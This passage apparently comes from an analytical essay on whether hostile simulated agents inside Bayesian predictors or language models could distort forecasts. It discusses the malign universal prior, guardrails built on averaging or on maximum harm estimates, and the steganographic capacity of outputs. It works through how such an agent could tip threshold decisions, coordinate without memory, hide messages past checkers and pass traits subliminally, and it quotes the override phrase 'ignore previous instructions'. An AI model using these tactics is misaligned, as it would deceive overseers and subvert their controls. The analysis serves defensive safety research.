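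The agents then keep predicting well as long as nothing important depends on the answer. When a decision they care about comes up, they distort the prediction. In the dam example, they would correctly predict the rainfall, the river levels and the fate of every other dam for years, and then move one figure by a percentage point. Their hypothesis loses weight as soon as the real data contradict it, but by then someone has acted on the forecast. Christiano expects some agents to always predict honestly, but thinks most would have an agenda and would eventually give up some of their weight to advance it.

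### Whether the agents could succeed

Xu summarizes the argument in three claims: many programs contain agents with preferences, these agents will try to influence the prior, and they will be able to do so effectively. Most of the dispute is about the last claim.

One objection is that the agents couldn't tell how their actions affect the simulation's output. In the usual formal set-up, a program writes its output to a tape that nothing inside the simulated universe can read, so the agents can't observe which features of their universe end up as data. Even if they guessed the right feature, they wouldn't know how it was encoded, because for every program that writes a 1 in some situation, an equally simple one writes a 0. And if someone is still simulating them, their universe has presumably been producing the right data already. It would then be sensible to change nothing, especially as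 a false prediction might get their simulation switched off.

Christiano replied that the agents don't need to know which channel a program reads. They can try many channels that take little effort, and the plan works if a small fraction of the programs that contain them read one of those channels. The intended hypothesis has a similar problem, since only a tiny fraction of the programs that simulate our universe read out this camera. The agents would design their signals to be easy for a program to find, which nobody did for the camera. Even if a civilisation has only a 1% chance of making the attempt, the hypothesis loses less than 7 bits.

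Another objection is that a program could make the anthropic update directly, favouring data that matter to decision-makers. It would contain no agents, so there would be no risk of betrayal. Christiano answers that describing the universal prior inside itself usually takes a long program, while a shorter program can produce life that makes the same update.

A sceptic put rough numbers on this comparison:

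| What the hypothesis has to specify | Best guess (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet produced output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The agents guess a channel they can control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to betray | 5 | 1–12 |
| *Alternative:* a program makes the update with no agents | 30 | 18–100 |

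The best guesses for the agents add up to 96 bits, 66 more than for the alternative, so the honest program would outweigh the agents by a factor of nearly 10^20. But with the low end of each range for the agents and the high end for the alternative, the agents need 47 bits and the alternative needs 100, so the agents would outweigh the honest program by a factor of nearly 10^16. These estimates are too loose to settle the matter, and no one has a way to measure them.

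*am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that the agents would have to understand someone's prior well enough to control it, with less computing power than that person needs to use it. A commenter replied that such gaps are common because different algorithms often solve the same problem with very different efficiency.

Opinion has moved in both directions. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) explains that he now takes the argument more seriously because the universal prior does not treat the reasoner as part of the world it reasons about. The prior gives no extra weight to the hypothesis that its predictions are computed on a physical machine, although anything that makes inferences about our universe is inside that universe. Wyeth thinks a mistake like this may leave room for an attack, but he still has many doubts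 about whether the attack would work.

No algorithm can compute the universal prior exactly, and a neural network has nowhere near the capacity to simulate a universe until civilisations appear, so the literal version of the argument is a remote threat to a dam forecast. However, David Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that Solomonoff induction isn't essential and a more general argument can replace it.

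The part of Christiano's argument that matters most for a practical engine doesn't depend on other universes either. If an agent predicts accurately until the moment it deviates, past accuracy alone can't distinguish it from an honest hypothesis. A good record is much weaker evidence about a question on which the agent would have a special reason to cheat than about the questions in the record.

### When a language model predicts a hostile AI

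Hubinger and colleagues, in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), describe a more immediate way a hostile agent could shape the answers. Suppose a researcher who wants help with AI safety gives a pretrained language model the title page of a paper from 2040 that presents a complete solution. By 2040, powerful AI systems may write much of the scientific literature, and some of them may be hostile. The model may then predict what a hostile AI would write to mislead readers.

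If such an AI probably wrote the paper, a model that predicts the paper accurately will produce misleading text. This simulated agent could be far more capable than the villains in human fiction, as long as the model can predict what it would do.

Asking for better work can make the problem worse. Suppose, to take invented figures, that the model initially gives a 90% chance that people wrote the paper, 8% that a friendly AI did and 2% that a hostile one did. The researcher's prompt describes a paper so brilliant that either kind of AI would be 100 times as likely as people to have produced it. After this update, the probability of a hostile author is

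(0.02 × 100) / (0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 100 + 0.02 × 100) ≈ 18%.

The researcher has made a hostile author nine times as likely just by asking for something impressive. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking only for things that people could plausibly have written, and describing situations in which powerful AI is unlikely to exist. Both precautions make the model safer but limit the superhuman help that made it attractive.

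Hubinger and colleagues also discuss *anthropic capture*, which is closer to Christiano's worry. If a predictor thinks it is probably in a simulation run by a hostile AI, it may predict whatever that AI would want it to predict.

The danger to an inference engine would vary a lot with the question. A request for the failure probability of an ordinary dam looks like a request for the kind of report engineers have often written. But suppose an official asks whether a new AI system is safe enough to control a power grid, and phrases the question as an excerpt from a future inquiry. A hostile AI might well be the author of such a report, and it would care a great deal about the answer. The simulated agent can therefore be most likely to appear on the questions it has most reason to manipulate.

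### The reply from Scientist AI

If a malicious agent best explains the data, Bengio and colleagues rely on the two defences already described: questioning the Predictor would expose the agent, and the predicted harm would rise. They add that the honest posterior can contain models of malicious agents without itself being a malicious agent, because updating on a fixed dataset gives it no objective over its own outputs.

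They also expect these explanations to be rare. They intend the prior to be broad and neutral, and give the example of a prior over causal models that favours short descriptions. They argue that most mechanisms lack the coordinated structure a difficult harmful plan would need, so those that could support one should make up a small part of the space of models.

But a prior that favours short descriptions closely resembles the universal prior. Bengio and colleagues describe each causal model as a program and require the prior to give every program some weight, including any that contain hostile agents. If each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, then a billion programs that are each 40 bits longer than some short program together have only about a thousandth of its weight. So a tiny minority of hostile models could still matter if they were short, and Christiano claims that some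 of them are very short.

In other respects the Scientist AI design is better protected than the camera. Its causal models describe statements about the world and follow the order of time, while a program under the universal prior can produce the camera's bits in any way. The models also include variables for the engine's own released answers, which partly corrects the mistake that bothered Wyeth.

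Questioning the Predictor could be a strong defence. Suppose the honest posterior gives 60% to the hypothesis that a hidden actor is shaping the data. If someone asks whether such an actor exists, the answer should be at least 60%. The actor can't lower this probability by lying, because it comes from the weight of the hypothesis rather than the actor's testimony. A language model that answers in character lacks this protection, since a lying character would deny that it is shaping the data.

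The claim about predicted harm is less secure, because it depends on the kind of agent. If a contractor has falsified the dam's sensor readings, a model that includes him will predict hidden cracks, and the estimated risk will rise, as it should. But the agents in Christiano's argument control everything their hypothesis predicts, including the harm. They could make it predict that releasing the false figure is safe, and no data would contradict that wrong prediction until after the release. The Guardrail's average would then include a low risk estimate from the hypothesis it is most needed to guard against, and the defence would depend mainly on someone asking about hidden actors.

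The reply also depends on the hostile explanation having most of the posterior probability. A questioner who learned that a hidden actor had a 3% probability might reasonably not investigate further, but even a small weight can change a decision when the honest answer is close to a threshold.

The hostile process could also be hidden in the network's weights rather than in the posterior. There it would produce plausible explanations while underestimating harm at run time. Bengio and colleagues concede that a network might hold beliefs it cannot express as statements, so no explanation would reveal them. They again answer that the process would need many coordinated errors, which should be rare.

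That is a reasonable answer if the agent has a long plan, but a weak one if it needs only a single small error. If a character distorts the dam figure by one point, the error is deliberate, but it happens only once, so it doesn't form a coordinated pattern.

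## How much of an answer the simulated agent controls

Whether a character can move the dam figure by even one point depends on how much of the engine's belief its explanation holds. A Bayesian engine averages over many explanations, and each one's share of belief is its posterior weight. Suppose the explanation that contains the agent has weight *w*. The agent makes that explanation predict *a*, and the other explanations together predict *r*. The engine's answer is then

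answer = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *r*.

If an honest prediction from the agent's explanation would have been *h*, the agent changes the answer by *w* × (*a* − *h*). Both *a* and *h* lie between 0 and 1, so the change can't exceed *w*. However clever it is, an agent with 2% of the weight can move an answer by at most two percentage points.

In the dam example, control over two percentage points of the answer can be enough to change the ministry's decision. Suppose the honest answer under every explanation is a 9% chance of failure, but the agent says 100%. The answer becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.09, or about 10.8%, and the ministry drains the reservoir. If the honest figure were 3%, the answer would rise only to about 4.9%, and the reservoir would stay full. This agent changes the outcome only when the honest figure is between about 8.2% and 10%.

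An agent that wants the reservoir left full has much less power. Saying 0% multiplies the honest figure by 0.98, which changes the decision only if that figure is between 10% and about 10.2%. A small weight can raise an unlikely event's probability a lot but can hardly lower it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) uses the term dominance for the underlying property that the average gives an event at least *w* times the probability that any one hypothesis gives it, where *w* is that hypothesis's weight. An agent with 2% of the weight can therefore keep any event's probability at or above 2% by giving it 100%.

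This mostly helps the Guardrail. Suppose an honest estimate of the chance that an answer leads to harm is 30%. An agent that says 0% lowers the estimate to 29.4%, and the Scaffold still withholds the answer, provided that the other explanations predict the harm. But the agent could easily invent a danger. If the honest estimate is one in a million, the agent can claim that releasing the answer makes harm certain and that withholding it makes harm impossible. The estimated chance of harm if the answer is released then rises to about 2%, Δ is about 9.9, and the Scaffold blocks a harmless answer.

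The limit holds only for an engine that computes the average exactly. A trained network approximates the average, so a process hidden in its parameters could have more influence than the share of belief that the evidence supports. The shares of different agents also add up if the agents have the same goal, so ten agents with 2% each could together move an answer by 20 percentage points.

### Averaging and sampling

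A language model that writes out its answer picks one word at a time, and each word narrows down who could be writing. A finished answer is therefore closer to a single draw from the possible writers than to an average over them. If the agent's explanation has a weight of 2%, the agent supplies the whole answer 2% of the time. Over 100 independent draws, it supplies at least one answer with probability 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. The agent can't choose which one, so this is of little use if it cares about one particular dam, but it would probably succeed if it only wanted at least one of 100 reservoirs drained.

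An engine can also draw several explanations and average their probabilities. The table shows the chance that the ministry drains the reservoir if the agent always says 100% and every other explanation gives the honest figure.

| How the engine forms its answer | Honest figure 3% | Honest figure 9% |
|---|---|---|
| One draw | 2% | 2% |
| Average of 10 draws | 18% | 18% |
| Average of 100 draws | 0.1% | 60% |
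| Exact average | 0% | 100% |

Averaging a few draws can be worse than taking just one. If the agent turns up once in ten draws, its answer gets a tenth of the weight in the average instead of a fiftieth, which raises an honest estimate of 3% to 12.7%. This matters for Scientist AI because Bengio and colleagues regard the exact average as intractable and approximate it with a small number of sampled statements. Drawing more samples would help in the 3% case but make things worse in the 9% case, where the exact average is itself over the threshold.

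### How a prompt can raise the weight

The weight of 2% isn't fixed, since whatever the engine reads before it answers is also evidence about which explanation is right. *To Learn is to Wander* (2026), a paper about learning on graphs, derives the rule for an engine whose prior mixes two families of explanations. In the present case, if L_agent and L_rest are the probabilities that the agent's explanation and the others give to the prompt, the new weight is

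*w* × L_agent / (*w* × L_agent + (1 − *w*) × L_rest).

A prompt that is 100 times as likely under the agent's explanation as under the alternatives raises that explanation's weight from 2% to about 67%, and one that is 1,000 times as likely raises it to about 95%. Ten independent details can together have the larger effect even if each is only twice as likely under the agent's explanation, because their factors multiply to 1,024.

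In a pretrained language model, *w* is the probability that the character is writing the text. It approaches 1 when the prompt names the character, imitates its style at length or asks for something that few other writers could produce, as in Hubinger and colleagues' request for a brilliant paper from 2040. Pasting the character's earlier answers into a new prompt may have the same effect, because they are samples of its writing. Once *w* is close to 1, the limit on influence has no effect. A plain question with inspection data attached should usually keep *w* low, since ordinary engineers often write such things.

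Scientist AI has some protection against instructions inserted into its input. If a user pastes in a document that says "ignore previous instructions", contextualization records that some source wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect partial robustness to such attacks, but their safety argument doesn't cover adversarial queries. The record is still evidence. If a hidden agent would be unusually likely to write a document, even an honest engine should give that agent more weight after seeing it.

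### What a visible lie costs

An engine that keeps learning penalises an explanation that predicts badly. Suppose the ministry asks whether a river will flood this spring. The agent says 99% and the other explanations say 9%. If there is no flood, the agent's explanation had given a probability of only 0.01 to what happened, so its new weight is

0.02 × 0.01 / (0.02 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.91) ≈ 0.0002.

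The simulated agent can now move the next answer by only about a fiftieth of a percentage point. Honest behaviour won't restore its influence, because an explanation that predicts exactly as well as its rivals keeps the same weight relative to them. To get back to a weight of 2%, it would have to outpredict them by a combined factor of 91.

A subtler agent would tell a smaller lie, such as 59%, which still raises the answer to the flood question to 10%. If no flood comes, the agent's weight falls only to about 0.9%. With that weight, it could not push another honest answer of 9% over the threshold, but it could push one of 9.5%. The trust the agent builds up before its first lie therefore lets it change a small number of decisions, and it can change more if it waits for cases that are already close to the threshold.

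Dominance also limits the total damage. If the true explanation starts with weight *w*_true, the engine gives the whole sequence of events at least *w*_true times the probability that the true explanation gives it. Its total expected excess loss, measured in nats, therefore cannot exceed ln(1/*w*_true). *Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* gives the same ceiling for the Hellinger divergence, another measure of error. Moving a forecast from an honest 9% to 10.8% adds about 0.0018 nats of expected loss. If the true explanation starts with 98% of the weight, the ceiling is about 0.02 nats, which allows about 11 such distortions. If it starts with a millionth of the weight, the ceiling allows about 7,600.

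None of this applies to an engine that has stopped learning. The Predictor learns only in training, so the agent loses no weight for a lie until a later training run includes the outcome. Until then, an agent with 2% of the weight keeps it for every question. If the engine assesses 500 dams and the honest figures for 40 of them are between 8.2% and 10%, the agent can have all 40 reservoirs drained before anyone updates the engine.

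A lie also incurs no penalty if nobody observes the outcome. Some questions concern the distant future, and others concern matters such as a person's intentions, which Bengio and colleagues class as unobservable. Sometimes people's response to the answer prevents anyone from checking it, as when the ministry drains the reservoir and never learns whether it would have failed if left full. The loss bounds in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* assume that decisions do not influence the environment, and a ministry that acts on forecasts violates that assumption.

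### Two theorems about hostile hypotheses

With averaging, every explanation influences the answer in proportion to its weight. A more cautious engine could instead act only where all the plausible explanations agree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) applies this idea to a program that imitates a human demonstrator while both act in a world that never resets.

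The imitator ranks its models of the demonstrator by posterior weight. A model counts as a top model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any top model gives. These minimum probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. For example, suppose there are two top models, an honest one that assigns a 90% probability to an official approving a permit and a hostile one that assigns 20%. The minimum is 20% for approval and 10% for refusal, so the imitator asks the official the other 70% of the time.

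As long as the true model is in the top set, a hostile model can't make the imitator more likely to choose an action by itself than the demonstrator would be. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is now the prior weight of the true model. They also prove that the questions become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and |A| is the number of actions, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

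|A| × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12).

This bound is finite but very large. With two actions, *w* = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the set with probability at least 99%, but the bound on the sum is about 5 × 10^15. The theorem on bad events, which guarantees that an event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the imitator, is also weak in practice. With the same values, the event's probability under the demonstrator would have to be below roughly 10^−73,000 for the bound to be informative, even over a single step.

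The method can be practical even when its guarantee is too weak to be useful. In the paper's toy example, it did much better than the bounds suggest. An imitator learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

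The guarantee also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. It requires a good choice of α, which depends on the unknown prior weight of the truth, and they can't offer general guidance on estimating that weight. Someone must be available to answer the imitator's questions. An inference engine has no demonstrator who knows whether the dam will fail, so it would have to abstain instead of asking. If one top explanation assigned failure a probability of 9% and the agent's assigned it 100%, the minimum would be 9% for failure and 0% for survival, leaving 91% unassigned. The agent couldn't raise the probability of failure above 9%, but it could stop the engine from giving a useful answer.

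In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) apply the same selection rule to estimates of harm. They compare the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote fails if that member is outvoted, but the committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than that member's. Their engine therefore takes the highest estimate among the theories in the top set.

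The proof relies on the true theory rarely losing much weight. If the true theory generates the data, the inverse of its posterior weight doesn't rise in expectation, so the chance that this inverse ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1%. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight never falls below δ times its prior weight. If α is smaller than δ times that prior weight, then with the same probability the true theory always stays in the top set and the highest estimate is never below the true risk. For example, if the true theory has a prior weight of 5% and δ is 1%, α must be below 0.0005.

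Taking the highest estimate among the top set of theories works even against an agent that holds most of the weight. Suppose a hostile theory with 98% of the weight gives a 0% chance of harm, and the true theory, with the other 2%, gives 30%. The average is 0.6%, while the highest estimate is 30%. But the same rule lets any hostile theory in the top set block an action by itself by inventing a harm, whereas averaging would limit its effect in proportion to its weight.

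Bengio and colleagues tested how much reward this caution sacrifices in a game with ten possible actions and at most 25 steps, which ended in an explosion if a reward exceeded a threshold. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also little reward. With α near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. For values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged across theories. Even a guardrail that used the true theory often failed if it allowed a 10% risk at each step, since taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of an explosion. None of the theories in the game was hostile, so the experiment didn't test how well the guardrail defends against hostile theories.

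The 2024 theorem also requires the true theory to have some prior weight. Otherwise, the posterior may never settle. If a coin is fair but the engine's only hypotheses are a bias towards heads and an equal bias towards tails, its belief will swing infinitely often between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. An agent in one of those hypotheses would repeatedly gain almost all the weight without predicting better than its rival in the long run.

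Unrecorded harm is another problem, because one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when someone records it. The data cannot distinguish them while the records are accurate, and once the records fail, the wrong theory fits the data better. Bengio and colleagues reply that with a small enough α, both theories remain in the top set until the first failure. If the true theory counts tampering with the records as harm, an engine could try to prevent that first case. Any practical engine would be a neural network that only approximates these posteriors, and they leave open how to correct for its errors.

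### Coordination without memory

Simulated agents could carry out a plan that involves many answers even if the Predictor keeps no memory between queries, because agents that share a goal can coordinate without communicating. Suppose a character wants as many reservoirs drained as possible. Each question about a dam re-creates the character with the same goal, and each time it concludes that it should overstate the risk, without needing to know about the other dams.

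A shared goal also makes a long series of errors far more likely than it would be if the errors were independent. Suppose 0.1% of networks contain such a character, and in those networks each of 100 critical errors occurs with probability 99%. In all other networks, each error occurs independently with probability 0.9%. Any particular error then appears in about 1% of networks, so an estimate that assumed independence would put the probability of all 100 at 0.01^100, or 10^−200. The actual probability is about 0.001 × 0.99^100, or one in 2,700. To reach the same probability for the 10,000 errors in the mental-health example, the character would have to produce each one with probability 99.99%. Long plans are therefore still harder than short ones, but their difficulty depends on how reliable the character is and how often networks contain it.

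Some plans do need memory. A character can't overstate the risk for exactly three dams and then stop, or alternate between two ministries, unless the questions contain information about what has already happened. Questions often contain such information, and a date or place name is enough to follow a rule such as "overstate the risk only for dams on this river". In Bengio and colleagues' design, the context for a harm estimate may also include earlier queries.

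In their random-walk example, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the Predictor's released forecast of an upward step influences the chance of that step. To steer the number towards 20, an agent only has to forecast a rise whenever it is below 20 and a fall whenever it is above. The agent needs no memory, because each question includes the current number. Bengio and colleagues show that a fully consequence-invariant Predictor could not follow this rule for a target of 20, though it could for a target of zero, where the rule is symmetrical.

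The limit on weight slows such steering but doesn't prevent it. With a weight of 2%, the agent can raise an honest forecast of 50% to 51% or lower it to 49%. The number then drifts towards the target by an average of 0.02 per step, which is too little to notice over a few dozen steps. Without an agent, the number would on average be about 250 away from where it started after 100,000 steps. With the agent, and an engine that isn't learning from the results, it would on average be about 25 away from the target by then, even though no forecast would have been wrong by more than one percentage point.

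## How many bits the outputs carry, and whether they can hide messages

In the random-walk example, the agent steers with two forecasts, 49% and 51%. A choice between two outputs carries one bit of information. More generally, the *bandwidth* of an output is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable outputs, so a choice among four carries two bits and a choice among 1,024 carries ten. The low-bandwidth oracle's answers carry few bits because it chooses them from a short list.

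### Counting the options

An engine that either reports a probability from 0.01 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01 or abstains has 100 possible outputs. The table compares this with other things an engine might release.

| Output | Number of options | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 |
| Probability to two decimals, or abstention | 100 | 6.6 |
| Three hypotheses, in order, from a fixed list of 20 | 6,840 | 12.7 |
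| Unrounded probability in a common 32-bit format | about 10^9 | 30 |
| Explanation of 200 words | about 10^300 | about 1,000 |

The last row needs an estimate, because most strings of letters aren't English. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) measured how predictable English is by having people guess passages one letter at a time. When they knew the preceding 100 letters, their first guess was right 80 times out of 100. A letter that the reader can guess carries little information. From the number of guesses people needed, Shannon calculated that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, counting spaces. Mahoney's *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation* puts the figure at 1.1 or less.

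Shannon puts the average English word at 4.5 letters, so 200 words with spaces are about 1,100 characters, and his range implies that they carry 660 to 1,430 bits. This assumes the text reads like ordinary English. If the engine could release any string of letters and spaces, the same 1,100 characters would carry about 5,200 bits. An explanation of a dam forecast is easier to predict than the literary prose Shannon used, because it has to be about the dam, so the real figure is probably towards the lower end of his range.

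### What a limit on bits limits

Suppose the agent wants some event E and can choose any of N outputs. If the engine instead released an output at random, the chance of E would be the average over all the outputs:

P(E | random output) = (1/N) × [P(E | output 1) + … + P(E | output N)].

None of the terms in the brackets is negative, so their sum is at least as large as the largest of them. Therefore

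P(E | best output) ≤ N × P(E | random output).

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 outputs, and an output picked at random would cause some event one time in a million. However intelligent the agent is, it can raise the event's probability to at most one in 10,000. It reaches this limit only if one output can lead to the event and the other 99 never do. The low-bandwidth oracle's protection comes from this limit.

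The limit weakens quickly as answers accumulate, because *k* answers with N options each allow N^*k* combinations. This holds even if each question depends on the earlier answers. Suppose a random series of answers would cause some disaster with a probability of one in a billion. With 100 options per answer, one well-chosen answer could raise this to at most one in 10 million, two answers to one in 100,000, three answers to one in 1,000, and four answers to one in 10. After five answers the limit is 10, which is no restriction because a probability can't exceed 1. A single 200-word explanation is also enough to remove the limit.

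Even when the limit is empty, to succeed the agent would still have to know which of the 10 billion possible series of five answers works. It may also have fewer options than the engine does. In the last section, an agent with 2% of the posterior weight could move an honest forecast of 9% to anywhere between 8.8% and 10.8%. After rounding, its only options are 9%, 10% and 11%. If the agent had three options for every answer, and choosing among them at random would cause the disaster one time in a billion, the limit would become empty only after 19 answers.

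### Why bits do not measure stakes

The dam example shows that this limit can be a poor guide to influence. Ninety of the 100 possible outputs are probabilities of at least 10%, so a random output would lead the ministry to drain the reservoir 90% of the time. By choosing its output, the agent can raise the chance of draining to 100%, a factor of 1.1, or 0.15 bits. Yet its influence is still 1 when the honest answer is 9%, because influence compares the agent's answer with an honest one, while the limit compares it with a random one.

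Low bandwidth therefore protects best against outcomes that very few possible outputs would cause. For example, an agent that wants an engineer to build a device to its own design has to transmit that design. If the design takes 10,000 bits to specify, the agent would need about 1,500 answers given to two decimal places, and the engineer would have to recognise them as a design. But when people have already narrowed a decision to two options, one bit is enough to settle it, whether the decision is about draining a garden pond or a reservoir above a city. More bits also don't guarantee more influence, since a thousand-bit explanation has none if nobody reads it.

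### Messages inside ordinary outputs

Influence on the ministry works through the plain meaning of the answer. An agent might also want to reach a different reader, without the ministry noticing. *Steganography* means hiding a message inside an output that looks ordinary. In 1998 the cryptographer Christian Cachin proposed a way to measure how well hidden such a message is, which *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates. Let C be the probability distribution of ordinary outputs and S the distribution of outputs that contain messages. The system is ε-secure if

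KL(C, S) = Σ C(*y*) × log [C(*y*) / S(*y*)] < ε,

with the sum running over all outputs *y*. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again. If it is zero, the system is *perfectly secure*: the two distributions are identical, so nobody who only reads the outputs can do better than guess whether they contain messages.

For example, suppose an honest engine would write "likely" in half of its explanations and "probable" in the other half, with no difference in meaning. An agent could use this choice to send one bit per explanation. If its messages lead it to use each word equally often, the divergence is zero. If they lead it to use "likely" 60% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02 nats per explanation. An observer who knew the honest frequencies would then need about 230 explanations, on average, before the evidence favoured a hidden message by 100 to 1.

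*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) shows that the number of bits hidden in each output without leaving any trace can approach, but not exceed, the *entropy* of the ordinary outputs, which measures how unpredictable they are. An agent with only one possible output therefore can't hide anything in it.

A probability has much less room for hidden messages than its 6.6 bits suggest. The data and the prior determine the honest answer, so its entropy is zero. Anyone who could recompute it would notice any change, but real checkers can't recompute it exactly, so the agent can choose any value within their margin of error. If a checker can't tell whether 8%, 9% or 10% is right, the agent can choose among three values, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Over 1,000 such answers, the agent can hide about 1,600 bits, more than the whole content of a 200-word explanation.

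A hypothesis can hide more if the engine samples it. Suppose the Explainer would normally pick at random among eight equally good sets of statements. The choice has 3 bits of entropy, and an agent that controls it can use all 3 to hide a message with perfect security. If an honest Explainer would pick one set 99% of the time and a second set otherwise, the entropy is only 0.08 bits. There are far more options if the Explainer can word the statements freely. At about one bit per character, a 15-word statement has up to about 80 bits of entropy, although some of those bits are needed for its actual content.

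Cachin's model assumes that the observer knows the honest distribution and can use any test, but real detectors are cruder. In *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, Harmsen and Pearlman (2008) therefore define capacity relative to a particular detector, as the highest rate at which a sender can transmit while the chances of misreading and of detection both shrink to zero. One example detector flags a series of zeros and ones if more than half are ones. Of the 16 possible series of length four, 11 pass, which leaves the sender about 3.5 of the original 4 bits. At length 101, exactly half of the possible series pass, which leaves 100 of the 101 bits. A checker who only looked at whether an engine's answers were too high on average might leave nearly as much room for hidden messages.

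### Rounding and outside randomness

Rounding removes the digits that nobody can check. Suppose the checker's margin is one percentage point either side of 9%. If the probability is written to four decimal places, that range contains 201 values, which can carry 7.7 bits. Rounding to whole percentages reduces this to three values and 1.6 bits. Rounding to the nearest ten points turns all three values into 10%, leaving zero bits.

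But coarse rounding can change the ministry's decision even when no agent is involved. If the honest figure is 9%, the ministry now reads 10% and drains the reservoir. Its threshold of 10% has in effect become 5%. The ministry could change its rule, but there would still be a boundary somewhere. If the honest figure were 15%, for instance, a margin of one point would let the agent choose between a report of 10% and one of 20%.

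The Scaffold could instead add random noise to the figure. If it adds −1, 0 or +1 percentage points with equal probability, a reader can no longer be sure which of the three values the agent chose, and the capacity falls from 1.6 bits to two thirds of a bit. Harmsen and Pearlman point out that noise can also make a carefully disguised signal trigger the detector. The noise would again distort decisions near a threshold, because an honest 9% would become 10% a third of the time.

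How much information a sampled output can carry depends on where the randomness comes from. In a language model, separate code draws each word from the network's probabilities. If this code uses random numbers from outside the network and the probabilities are honest, the output has the same distribution whatever message the agent wants to send, so it carries no information about the message. To send anything, the agent must distort the probabilities. Suppose a checker would notice more than a small distortion, so the agent can only switch the probability of "likely" between 52% and 48%. Each draw then carries about 0.001 bits, and the agent would need roughly 870 draws to send what it could send in one by choosing the word freely.

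This protection depends on someone checking the probabilities as well as the text. Otherwise the network could make one word almost certain, so that the outside draw made no difference, while the text still looked ordinary. A component that chooses among finished drafts also restores some capacity to hide messages. If the network writes 16 explanations and picks which one to release, its choice carries up to 4 bits.

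### Who could read a hidden message

A hidden message has no influence unless something responds to it. A later run of the same model could read the message if someone included the earlier answers in the new question. The two runs wouldn't need to agree on a code in advance, because both would use the same weights to write and interpret the message. This could supply the memory that some plans need. For example, to overstate the risk for exactly three dams and then stop, a character must keep a count from zero to three. That count takes 2 bits, and two dam forecasts could hold it because each can carry 1.6 bits.

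The reader could also be another AI, perhaps one that can send emails or run programs. A message to such a system could have much larger effects than a message to a Predictor, since the Scaffold limits what a Predictor can do. But a different network would need to share a convention with the sender to interpret the message in the same way, which is more likely if the two come from the same base model or learned from similar text.

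A model trained on the outputs doesn't need to decode a hidden message to be affected by it, because training changes the model's weights directly. Bengio and colleagues rule out one version of this by forbidding the use of the Predictor's deployed outputs to compute training gradients, the signals that adjust a network's weights. Their rule doesn't apply to a company that collects published answers and trains its own model on them. Published answers might also end up in a later training dataset for Scientist AI itself, where contextualization should record them as claims.

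### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues found that a model can pick up another model's traits from data that seem unrelated to those traits. They called this *subliminal learning*, and *Nature* published their paper the following year. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. The experimenters tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue short sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. They then train a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining replies without the instruction about owls. When they ask the student about its favourite animal, it often names owls.

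A control group shows that training on numbers doesn't have this effect by itself. In a replication with cats, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports that the base model chose cats in 3.1% of its responses. A student trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher chose them in 2.9%, and a student trained on numbers from a teacher biased toward cats chose them in 91.1%.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student shared a base model, but not when, for example, the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model. They also gave a theoretical reason, which a simplified calculation can illustrate. Let Δ be the small difference between the teacher's weights and the shared starting weights, and let J be the matrix that converts small changes in weights into changes in outputs on the training prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by JΔ. One small training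 step of size η, which reduces the squared difference, changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's own is

Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

So imitating the teacher on any prompts moves the student in the teacher's general direction, unless the teacher's change has no effect on those prompts. The student also tends to pick up traits that don't appear in the prompts. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different matrix J, and the overlap can be negative.

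Later work has weakened, but not overturned, the condition that teacher and student share a base. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that the student needs the teacher's starting weights to trace the numbers back to the same trait. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small language models that differed in starting weights, training data, size or architecture, and found statistically significant transfer in every case, though it was usually much weaker than between identical models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of students gave the target animal a higher probability than any control student did, with a median gain among them of 35 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the training data both differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points.

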